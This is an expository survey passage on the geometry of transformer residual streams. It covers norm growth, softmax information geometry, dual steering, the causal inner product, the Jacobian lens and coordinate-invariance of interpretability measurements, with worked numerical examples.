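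An early report of this growth was *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023), which found that vectors in GPT-2 XL lengthen by about 4.5% per layer. Over the model's 48 layers, that multiplies the length by about eight. Some newer models show far more growth. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) measured average lengths at the last position of sentences that mention time spans from a day to 500 years:

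| Model | Length at first layer | Length at final layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.7 | 3,015.6 | 192× |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 670.2 | 90× |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 139× |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.7 | 1,887.4 | 113× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× |
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× |

Within the Qwen family, the growth in vector length does not track model size, and the length does not grow by a constant percentage from layer to layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth of 32.6% per layer in the base version of Qwen3-8B over the range of layers it analysed. At that rate, 35 steps would multiply the length by more than 19,000, so the length must grow much more slowly across most of the layers.

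Growth in vector length can produce false discoveries. *Time in the Residual Stream* also computed susceptibility, a quantity from physics proportional to the variance of the vectors along one direction. Variance grows with the square of length, so longer vectors near the output pushed susceptibility above a million, which looked like a sudden transition in how the models represent time. A related measure that ignores scale instead peaked in the middle of the network and then declined.

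Late layers could compensate with larger updates, but this requires larger weights, which training usually penalises. Figliolia and Millidge argue that late layers therefore tend to have little influence. They trained ordinary models and models of their own design with 18 to 40 layers, keeping the number of parameters the same. In the ordinary models, the total angle through which a vector turned grew more slowly than the number of layers, while in their design it grew roughly in proportion. Their design also reached a lower training loss at every depth, with the largest gains in the deepest models. The lower loss can't be credited to the handling of length alone, because the design makes several other changes, such as removing the part of each update that points along the current vector.

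Vectors in larger models also turn only slightly from one layer to the next. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the residual vectors at neighbouring layers of Llama and Qwen models have very high cosine similarity, often close to 1. It attributes this to the vectors generally tending to point in a similar direction, but small updates to long vectors would have the same effect.

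A model can predict well without its residual vectors growing longer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists many attempts to limit the growth, including scaling down each layer's normalised input and splitting the residual stream into several. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the length constant. Given a residual vector (10, 0) and a layer output (3, 1), one of their methods drops the part of the output that lies along the residual vector, adds the remaining (0, 1), and scales the sum back to length 10. This turns the vector by up to 5.7°. In GPT-2-style models with 24 and 36 layers, their methods reached lower losses than the standard design.

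### Lengths within a layer and across layers

Within a single layer, lengths are often similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) recorded the last residual vector for 5,918 question-answer pairs. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation of the lengths was at most 8.5% of their mean. Across eight models, the maximum was 14.6%. When vectors have equal lengths, those closest in distance are also closest in angle.

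*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports exceptions to this similarity in length. The first token of a prompt has its own distribution of lengths in Llama and Qwen models, and lengths vary much more in Gemma models, which also normalise the output of each layer.

Comparing lengths at different layers is harder to justify. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that one can multiply the residual stream by a different positive number at each depth without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer computes

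h(l) = h(l−1) + F(norm(h(l−1)))

where F stands for everything the layer does to the normalised copy. Now multiply the stream by 2 from layer 20 onward. At layer 20, the modified network doubles the whole sum, including the part carried over from layer 19. Every later layer receives a vector twice as long, which normalisation turns into the same input as before, so F gives the same output. The modified network doubles this output before adding it, which keeps the sum at exactly twice its old value. The final normalisation removes the factor of 2, and the logits are unchanged.

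Mazaheri tested this doubling on Qwen3.5-9B. No logit changed by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error, but a measure of how strongly the vector at layer 19 affects the final vector exactly doubled. Researchers who compared that measure across layers would have found a difference that does not appear in the model's predictions.

Mazaheri adds the caveat that the modified network has a different architecture from the ordinary transformer, although the two compute the same function. The modified network has to multiply the old stream by a number when it passes from layer 19 to layer 20, while an ordinary transformer carries the stream forward without this multiplication. In a given ordinary transformer, then, the growth in length is a fact about its weights and affects how large a late update has to be, but we couldn't recover that growth from the function the model computes.

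The rescaling multiplies both the old stream and the layer's update by the same factor before they are added, so it doesn't change the angle through which the layer turns the vector or the ratios of lengths within that layer. A claim that layer 30 turns the vector by 2° is therefore safer to interpret than a claim that the vector is ten times longer at layer 30 than at layer 10.

### What angles and lengths carry

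If later layers respond to direction, vectors with similar directions should produce similar predictions. Haim and McNamee tested this in February 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took Wikipedia passages that all ended in a full stop and compared the residual vectors at the fourth position from the end, where the tokens differ from passage to passage. For each pair of vectors, they computed the angle, the Euclidean distance, and a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions.

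In the early layers, the angle between two vectors was unrelated to the difference in their predictions. In roughly the last third of the layers, pairs at smaller angles had more similar predictions. Euclidean distance, by contrast, had a negative or close to zero correlation with the difference in predictions. Shuffling the words removed any consistent relation between angle and prediction, so this relation depends on coherent text.

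Distance and angle give different results because distance also depends on the vectors' lengths. Haim and McNamee conclude from this that length carries information about the token and its context that has little to do with the prediction. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer this from the effect of length on the distances. When they compared the vectors of the final full stop, which is the same token in every passage, both distance and angle tracked the predictions. This suggests that the differences in length that distort the distances come largely from differences between tokens.

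The researchers also directly altered the residual vector at the last position as the models completed prompts such as "Two months from May is". When they gave it the average direction of prompts with a different answer but kept its length, the logits shifted towards that answer in the later layers. When they kept its direction but set its length to the average for that answer, there was almost no effect at any layer.

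The failure of the length intervention is weaker evidence than it looks. Normalisation removes the vector's length from the input to every later component, so changing the length can matter only by changing how far later updates turn the vector. The change was also probably small, since all the prompts end in the same word and vectors for the same word tend to have similar lengths. A tenfold change in length would be a stricter test.

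The direction intervention also did surprisingly little when applied to the input month instead of the last position, even in the early layers, where adding the difference between two months' average vectors worked well. Changing the length failed there as well, so this result doesn't mean that early layers use length. A likelier explanation is that replacing the direction discards the other information in the residual vector, which adding a vector keeps. Length can carry usable information in other networks, such as one toy model where it encodes the order of numbers.

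### Tokens as particles on a sphere

The most developed mathematical use of the point picture starts from the normalised copies. Since these lie on a sphere, apart from the gains, each token in a text can be treated as a particle that moves over the sphere from layer to layer. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) treats depth as time, normalisation as the constraint that holds the particles on the sphere, and attention as the force between them. One step of a simple version is

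x_i → normalise(x_i + Σ_j w_ij V x_j)

where V is the value matrix and w_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j.

In the simplest case, queries, keys and values are all equal to the token vectors themselves. Since all the vectors have the same length, the closer two vectors are, the higher their dot product. Attention then depends on distance, and each token moves towards the others, giving the most weight to those close by.

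For example, suppose two tokens are 60° apart on a circle of radius 1. The dot product of each token with itself is 1 and with the other is 0.5, so the softmax gives each token a weight of 0.62 on itself and 0.38 on the other. Adding the weighted average to each token and rescaling the result to length 1 turns it about 10° towards the other. The angle between them falls to 40°, and after a second step to 23°. If the stream keeps its growing length, as in an ordinary transformer, the second step reduces the angle only to 28°, because the same pull turns longer vectors less. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) analyses how the choice of normalisation changes the speed of contraction.

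Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* that when every layer has the same weights, tokens, modelled as particles, tend to gather around limiting shapes as depth goes to infinity. The initial tokens determine where these shapes lie, and the value matrix determines their type. Rigollet describes how tokens on the sphere first form several clusters, which can last a long time before merging into one.

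In language models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that clustering still occurs under this restriction. When the value matrix V is the identity, all tokens end up in a single cluster whatever the queries and keys are. The first token attends only to itself and stays where it is, and the others eventually join it. But *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) shows that this result does not hold for every value matrix. With some, a token can be pulled in two opposing directions, and if it attends strongly enough to itself in the right places, it can settle permanently at a point in between.

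The tokens in a trained model can't all merge by the last layer, because if every residual vector had the same direction there, the output layer would predict the same next token at every position. The clustering theorems don't conflict with this because they leave out the MLP and training. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) includes both, although only a simplified MLP learns in its model. It proves that the tokens still cluster in the early layers but can spread out again near the output, and that a single training step is enough to cause this spreading.

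Measurements in trained models fit this later version better than a steady collapse. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) estimated how many dimensions the token vectors of a prompt spread over at each depth, for 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. The number was lowest between the first and last measured layers, then rose again, in 99.97% of combinations. The pattern still appeared in 91% when all the vectors were given the same length, so it depends mostly on their directions. In the ordinary models that Figliolia and Millidge trained, normalised vectors also spread over more dimensions in the later layers.

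These results support contraction followed by expansion, but they don't show that the tokens form clusters. Points spaced evenly along a line occupy one dimension but form no clusters. The results also don't show that attention causes the contraction, since every layer of a real model has an MLP and its own weights too. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tokens were spread over more dimensions in prompts whose next tokens the models predicted badly. This is a correlation, and hard prompts may simply contain more varied text.

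## Measuring distance by the change in the model's predictions

The distances and angles in the previous sections are computed from the vectors alone. Another way to compare two final states is by the next-token probabilities they produce, so that states are close if they lead to similar predictions. Changes to the vectors that don't affect the predictions, such as adding the same vector to every output vector, don't affect this distance either.

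The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for two predictions P and Q is the average of log(p/q) over tokens drawn from P, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens. If their logits are equal, each has a probability of 50%, and raising one logit by 1 raises that token's probability to 73%. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.12 nats. If the difference between the logits rises from 5 to 6, the token's probability rises from 99.3% to 99.8%, and the divergence is 0.0025 nats. Both steps move the state equally far in a straight line, but the first changes the prediction almost fifty times as much.

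KL divergence is not a metric in the sense of the first section, because it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The divergence from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1 is 0.120 nats, but from 1 to 0 it is 0.111. The divergence from 0 to 2 is 0.43, which is more than the 0.20 total for the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

### Two kinds of straight line

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, work out the geometry that follows from this choice. They start with the log-normaliser, the logarithm of the total by which softmax divides:

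A(h) = log Σ exp(h·w)

Here h is the final state, and the sum runs over the output vectors w. With two tokens whose logits are 0 and z, this is log(1 + e^z), a curve whose slope at z is the probability of the second token. At z = 0 the curve has height 0.693 and slope 0.5, so its tangent reaches 1.193 at z = 1, where the curve reaches 1.313. The gap of 0.120 equals the KL divergence from the example above. Between z = 5 and z = 6 the curve is almost straight, so the gap is nearly zero.

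The same holds in any number of dimensions. For two states h and k,

KL(h‖k) = A(k) − A(h) − m(h)·(k − h)

where m(h) is the slope of A at h. Mathematicians call such a gap between a convex function and its tangent a Bregman divergence. The slope m(h) is the expected output vector, the average of all output vectors weighted by the probabilities the state gives them. Park and colleagues call it the dual coordinate of the state. Unless some change of state leaves every probability the same, h and m(h) are two ways of specifying one prediction.

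Each set of coordinates has its own straight lines, and so its own midpoints. Consider one context that calls for "Paris" and another that calls for "Berlin", where "the" is a possible continuation of both:

| | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Second context | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% |
| Midpoint of the states | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| Midpoint of the dual coordinates | 45% | 45% | 10% |

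Averaging the two states averages their logits, so each token's probability becomes proportional to the geometric mean of its two original probabilities. This mean is √(0.9 × 0.001) = 0.03 for "Paris", which is lower than the 0.099 for "the". Averaging the dual coordinates instead mixes the two predictions.

Park and colleagues prove that each midpoint minimises an average KL divergence, but with the two arguments in opposite order. The midpoint of the states minimises the average divergence from itself to the two contexts. This divergence is large if the midpoint gives probability to a token that is very unlikely in one context, so the midpoint favours tokens that are plausible in both. The dual midpoint minimises the average divergence from the contexts to itself, which is large if it gives little probability to a token that is likely in either context.

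They found both patterns in trained models. The midpoint between the states for a "Paris" context and a "Berlin" context raised the probabilities of "the" and "called". In an image-text model, where a caption determines a softmax over pictures, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog more likely than either caption did.

A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it usually cannot produce an exact mixture of two predictions, and the dual midpoint is only the closest prediction it can make. In the earlier example, the token "pet" prevented an even split between "cat" and "dog". The theory also treats every vector as a possible state, but after a final RMSNorm the states lie on an ellipsoid. A straight line between two of them passes through the interior, which contains no states that the unmodified model can produce.

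### Steering in the dual coordinates

The usual way to steer a model with a linear probe is to take the vector β whose dot product with the state predicts a concept, such as whether the next word is feminine, and add a multiple of β to the state. Park and colleagues object that a probe and a state are different kinds of object. They add the probe to the dual coordinate instead:

m(h_new) = m(h) + tβ

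An example with three tokens shows the difference. The output vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0.5, 1) for "friend", so the probe β = (1, 0) gives the logit of "mother" minus that of "father". We start from a state that favours "father" and steer until "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| β added to the state | 34% | 34% | 32% |
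| β added to the dual coordinate | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |

Adding β to the state also raises the probability of "friend" relative to that of "father", because the output vector for "friend" points partly along β. The dual version changes only the first coordinate of the expected output vector. The second coordinate equals the probability of "friend", so that probability stays at 9%. The state follows a curve from (−4.5, −0.05) through (0, −1.62) to (4.5, −0.05), where the probability of "mother" reaches 90%.

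Park and colleagues prove that, among all states that give the probe a chosen value, the one whose prediction diverges least from the original, if there is one, lies on the dual path. Their proof takes the gradient of KL(h‖h_new) with respect to the new state, which is m(h_new) − m(h). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to every movement that keeps the probe's value fixed, so it must be parallel to β.

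The second half of the theorem, on side effects, needs stronger assumptions. The probe must give the concept's probability correctly at every state. The probabilities must also factorise, meaning that if "father" has 90% of the total for "father" and "mother", then "uncle" must have 90% of the total for "uncle" and "aunt", and so on for every pair. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence splits into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Fixing the probe's value fixes the first part, so minimising the total divergence also minimises the side effects.

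This argument fails for the divergence in the other direction, which is the one that adding a vector to the state minimises. In that direction, the concept's part of the divergence is weighted by the total probability of all the pairs after steering. Moving probability to neutral words such as "friend" reduces that weight, which explains the leak in the example.

In practice, a large dual step may have no solution. The expected output vector is a weighted average, so it can't leave the convex hull of the output vectors. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps Δh that satisfy

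Cov(h) Δh = εβ

where Cov(h) is the covariance of the output vectors under the current prediction. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", this covariance contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and the equation has no usable solution. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance solves the problem by first spreading the probability over more tokens. As a result, the method in use only approximates the path in the theorem.

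They tested it on Gemma-3-4B with over 300 word pairs, for concepts such as third-person verbs and switching from English to French, and on the image-text model MetaCLIP-2. Ordinary and dual steering both made the target concept nearly certain. For a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards third-person verbs gave much of the probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, ordinary steering temporarily ranked a picture of a cat with a dog first.

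Dual steering did better than ordinary steering on all three measures of side effects: the total probability of the word pairs, the KL divergence of everything unrelated to the concept, and changes in the ranking of unrelated tokens. Dual steering is designed to minimise quantities close to the first two, so the ranking result is more independent evidence. The advantage also depended on the probe. When the probe was the difference between the average states of two groups of contexts, ordinary steering often kept the first two measures nearly as steady, though the rankings still shifted.

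The theorem's assumption about the probe did not hold strictly. At the same probe value, dually steered states usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural contexts did. The experiments also measured only next-token probabilities, not whether the method produces better text.

### One inner product for every state

Three members of the same group, Park, Choe and Veitch, had earlier looked for a single inner product that would apply everywhere, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They point out that training depends only on the model's predictions, and that many different arrangements of the vectors give the same predictions. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the ordinary dot product between two output vectors to measure similarity in meaning.

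Their proposal is to choose an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular. Gender and language are independent in this sense because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't undergo both changes. They call an inner product with this property causal, and estimate it as

⟨u, v⟩ = u′ Cov⁻¹ v

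where Cov is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, counting every token equally. This is the same as whitening the output vectors, which means stretching and squeezing the space until they vary equally in all directions, and then taking the ordinary dot product.

The causal inner product was meant to connect reading a concept from a state with changing that concept. The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" gives a direction u for reading gender from a state. To change the gender, one adds Cov⁻¹u to the state. This changes the logit difference of any other pair, with direction v, in proportion to v′Cov⁻¹u, which is zero if the two concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this construction to put states and output vectors in one space.

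The formula resembles the step in dual steering, except that the covariance in dual steering depends on the current prediction. The two are equal at the zero state in a model without output biases, where every token has the same logit. The causal inner product therefore applies the local geometry of a prediction in which all tokens are equally probable to every state.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For every concept except thing-to-part, the word pairs shared a direction much more than random pairs did. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other, though some related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. Adding the gender direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the top prediction. But in later work, they point out that constant logit differences don't guarantee constant probabilities, because every other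 token also enters the softmax.

The estimate is also not unique, because making independent concepts perpendicular leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. The 2023 work sets them all to 1 without a principled reason. The method also needs pairs of single tokens. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Nguyen and Leng object that no such pair captures truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" can also differ as playing cards. Lee and colleagues note that a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge has no natural opposite to pair it with.

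### The same geometry for nonsense

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to categories. It reported that categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a tetrahedron. It also reported that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". The idea is that changing which animal a text is about should not change whether it is about an animal.

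Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues then tested whether these patterns need meaningful concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they ran the original code on five invented categories, each filled with around a hundred unrelated objects. The same right angles and polytopes appeared, and they appeared again when the researchers replaced the trained output vectors with random numbers. They also found that words for joy were roughly perpendicular to words for sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

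Their explanation is that whitening pushes the output vectors towards right angles, and random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. Random vectors also form polytopes just as easily, because in high dimensions a random point almost never lies inside the convex hull of a few others. Unreachable tokens are rare for the same reason.

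A small example shows how the hierarchical pattern can arise without any meaning. Suppose whitening makes the vectors of the letters a to f exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. If the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three letters, its dot product with the vector for "lant" is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. It is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two. (Golechha and colleagues write the sum of the letters instead of the average, for which this particular relation fails.)

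The right angle in this example depends on the parent's vector including the child's letter. High dimension alone would not produce it. If the parent and child vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference (child minus parent) is −0.71, whereas a right angle has a cosine of 0.

A later test on concepts from mathematics found nearly that value. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the same kind of estimate to internal vectors from two reasoning models, using 120 pairs of mathematical structures and their more general ancestors. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true ancestors, only slightly different from the −0.70 for unrelated concepts. The test used texts about each concept instead of output vectors, so it doesn't repeat the original experiment, but its results don't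 suggest a general law.

The criticism undermines the right angles and polytopes as evidence of learned structure. It doesn't apply to the finding that word pairs like "king" and "queen" share a direction, because Park and colleagues compared those pairs with random ones. Output vectors may also reflect hierarchy in a way that random vectors would not. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that the main directions of variation in Gemma 2B's output vectors separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, before finer ones. Nava and Wyart attribute this pattern to how often words appear together, without any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

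### Extending the idea to earlier layers

The geometry of softmax applies only where a vector enters a softmax, which includes the output layer and, within each attention head, the comparison of a query with its keys. A residual vector in a middle layer has no next-token distribution of its own, because its effect on the prediction depends on all the later layers and on the other positions in the text.

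In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to estimate that effect in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it the Jacobian lens. A small nudge to the residual vector at layer l and position t changes the final vector at t and at every later position. For small nudges the change is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

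J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

If a small change in some direction raises the logit of "seven" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another, the average effect is 0.2. Averaging separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a single prompt. To read a vector h from a middle layer, the researchers multiply it by J(l), then apply the usual normalisation and output layer. Setting J(l) to the identity gives the older logit lens, the direct use of the output layer that Lombardo and colleagues tried.

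The researchers use the lens to read vectors, not to measure distances, but it also implies a distance. Two vectors in the same layer are close if moving from one to the other would, on average, hardly change what the model goes on to write. This distance is approximate because the derivatives describe the effect of small changes, and two real residual vectors can be far apart.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of the word being copied. The lens's output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

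The lens gives every token a direction in each layer. The researchers approximated residual vectors by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. These combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variance between vectors.

They then tested whether the small part of a vector captured by the lens directions affects the model's answer more than the rest does. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they exchanged the chosen item's vector for another's. They split each concept's vector into the captured part, a median of 6–7% of its variance, and the rest, and scaled both to the same size. Exchanging the captured part brought the new item into the top five predictions in 59% of trials, against 5% for the rest. Some advantage was inevitable because the method selects directions by their effect on output, but the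 rest had surprisingly little influence on the answer given that it held most of the variance. In a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model.

Elie, in *J-space, open models*, applied the lens to several open models in experiments that an AI agent largely designed and ran. At most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect carried over to the next position, and only 3–6% in the deepest layers. Averaging over all later positions hides this difference. The measurements also changed with the texts used in the average, so a distance based on the lens depends on those texts as well as on the model.

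Elie also counted how many directions the lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens occupy, using the participation ratio. This ratio is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each independent direction. For example, three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because most of the variance is in the first. The count was between 200 and 600 in the middle layers.

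### How few directions vary near the prediction

When a model is confident, only a few directions can change its next prediction noticeably. The covariance in the dual-steering equation shows this because it includes only variation among tokens that have some probability. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports a related measurement for 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the number of dimensions over which residual vectors vary near the predicted token's output vector.

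Guda first removes the part of each residual vector that lies along the predicted token's output vector. The method then groups the directions in which the remaining vectors differ most across prompts, and forms a second group from those with the next-highest variance. On 224 prompts with one-token answers, the first group had a participation ratio of about 4 in instruction-tuned models, and the second about 10.5. On open-ended prompts, the first group's ratio averaged 13.6. Neither ratio grew with the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions.

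Guda calls these groups, together with the prediction direction, the "prediction interface", and argues that wider models keep it narrow while expanding the space around it. But the method removes the prediction direction and then chooses the groups by their variance, so they may not be the directions that affect the prediction most. The counts may also be low because the prompts were only 14 questions, each worded 16 ways. The participation ratio of everything outside the interface was between 33 and 65 and didn't grow with width either, so the constant size isn't unique to the interface.

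The prediction direction was also nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, at average angles of 84° to 87° depending on the prompts. Guda interprets this as keeping unrelated variation from affecting the model's prediction. But a random baseline, like the one Golechha and colleagues used against the polytopes, would give angles this wide by chance alone. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically at about 89° to any given axis and about 87° to the space that a dozen axes span.

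Guda's interventions give more direct evidence. Scrambling the first group changed the output immediately, while scrambling the second changed it only several tokens later. Since the first group has the most variance by construction, scrambling it may also move the vector further, which could explain part of the difference. Disrupting the remaining directions also affected the output, although each is only weakly aligned with the next token. Two residual vectors can therefore give similar next-token predictions and still differ in ways that affect later text.

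## Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

Two earlier examples changed a model's vectors without changing its predictions. Adding one vector to the whole output table reversed the order of the distances, and doubling the residual stream from layer 20 onward doubled a measure of one layer's influence. Both measurements fail the test from the first section. By that test, a quantity belongs to our description and not to the model if it changes when we rewrite the weights without changing the function the model computes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, require every claim about internal vectors to pass this test. The "group" in their title is a set of changes, such as all rotations, that we can combine and undo.

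### Rotating the whole stream

In a model with RMSNorm, we can rotate the entire residual stream once we fold the learned gains into the matrices that follow each RMSNorm. The gains scale each coordinate separately, but every normalised copy goes straight into a matrix, so we can scale that matrix's columns by the gains instead. RMSNorm then treats all directions alike, so applying a rotation R before it gives the same result as applying R after it.

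The rotated model needs these weights:

| Part of the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding vectors | e | Re |
| Matrices whose output goes into the stream (last matrix of attention, last matrix of the MLP) | W | RW |
| Matrices that take the stream as input (queries, keys, values, first layer of the MLP, output table) | W | WR′ |

R′, the transpose of R, reverses the rotation. Since (WR′)(Rx) = Wx, all queries, keys, neuron activations and logits stay the same.

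Suppose a rotation R turns the residual vector (3, 4) into (5, 0). It also turns a neuron's weight vector (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8), and the dot product of the two vectors is 3 both before and after. But the second coordinate of the residual vector drops from 4 to 0, so a researcher who interpreted that coordinate would find a strong signal in the original model and none in the rotated one. Distances and angles survive because they follow from dot products, and (Rx)·(Ry) = x·y for any two vectors.

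Two details slightly limit the freedom to rotate the coordinates. LayerNorm removes each vector's component along (1, 1, ..., 1), so it allows only rotations that leave this direction in place. In a model that uses one table for both embedding and output, folding the final normalization gains into the output table makes it differ from the embedding table, so the rotated model generally needs two tables.

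Doubling the embedding vectors and the output of every layer doubles every distance in the stream but, like the doubling from layer 20 onward, leaves the predictions practically unchanged. Strictly speaking, then, only angles and ratios of distances survive.

The next matrices can't undo a stretch along a single axis. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, the vector (1, 0) becomes ten times as long while (0, 1) keeps its length. Normalisation then divides the two by different amounts, and no fixed matrix can correct for a factor that varies from vector to vector. Without normalisation, the next matrices could undo any invertible map of the stream, so angles between residual vectors would be as arbitrary as single coordinates.

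### Queries and keys

Inside an attention head, the model uses only the dot product of a query with a key. Any invertible map of the queries can therefore be cancelled by the opposite map of the keys:

(Λq)·(Λ′⁻¹k) = q·k

Suppose an attention head has the query (1, 2) and two keys, (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The scores are 5 and −1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every key by 10, the query becomes (10, 2) and the keys become (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1). The scores are still 5 and −1, and the model computes exactly the same thing. But the cosine between the two keys has gone from −0.80 to 0.83, which means they have changed from nearly opposite to nearly parallel.

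Models with rotary position embedding allow fewer changes of coordinates. They rotate the coordinates of each query and key in pairs, by an angle that depends on the token's position, and any change must be compatible with these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that we can still turn each pair by its own angle and scale it by its own positive factor, provided the pairs rotate at different speeds. A head with 64-number queries then has 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. The angles between keys are still arbitrary, because the factors can differ from pair to pair. Some models, such as Qwen3, also normalise each query and key, but they apply learned gains afterwards, so we can still multiply the query gains by these factors and divide the key gains by them.

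This has practical consequences. KeyDiff, a method from 2025, saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights for the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. They don't dispute that the method works, only that key geometry explains why. Their alternative measures the difference between two keys by its effect on the scores:

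d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over the model's queries

With the single query from the example, this distance is 6 before and after the stretch. It measures how much attention scores would typically change if one key replaced the other.

### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers as long as the residual vector, and researchers often treat them as the same kind of direction. They behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every residual vector by 10, much as researchers do when they standardise each coordinate before fitting a probe:

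| | Original coordinates | First axis stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | (1, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Probe | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Probe's reading | 3 | 3 |
| Steering vector | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Reading after steering | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine of probe and steering vector | 1 | 0.20 |

The probe has to shrink along the stretched axis to keep its output the same, while the steering vector has to grow because it is the difference between two residual vectors that have both stretched. In this example, the two started out identical and ended up 79° apart. In general, if h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av and a probe w becomes A′⁻¹w.

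Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors works under every invertible change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. Any other conversion needs an inner product, such as the causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch or the ordinary dot product.

Rotations turn probes and steering vectors in the same way, so the angle between them stays the same. Doubling the residual stream doubles the steering vector and halves the probe, but both keep their directions. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore well defined in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, but the effect of adding the probe's raw coefficients to a residual vector depends on the scale of the stream. A 2023 method by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by scaling the probe's direction to length 1, then multiplying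 it by the standard deviation of the model's activations along that direction, so that the added vector scales with the activations. Finding out whether a probe's direction is a good one to steer along still requires an intervention.

### An audit of common measurements

Yao and colleagues sort the usual measurements by the largest set of coordinate changes each one survives. Each row of the table allows fewer changes than the row above, so more measurements survive.

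| Allowed change | What it includes | Measurements that now survive |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines; exact number of dimensions; whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity | Rotation or reflection, one common scale, plus a shift | Angles and cosines; main directions of variation; participation ratio; nearest neighbours |
| Isometry | Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Lengths and distances; size of a steering intervention |

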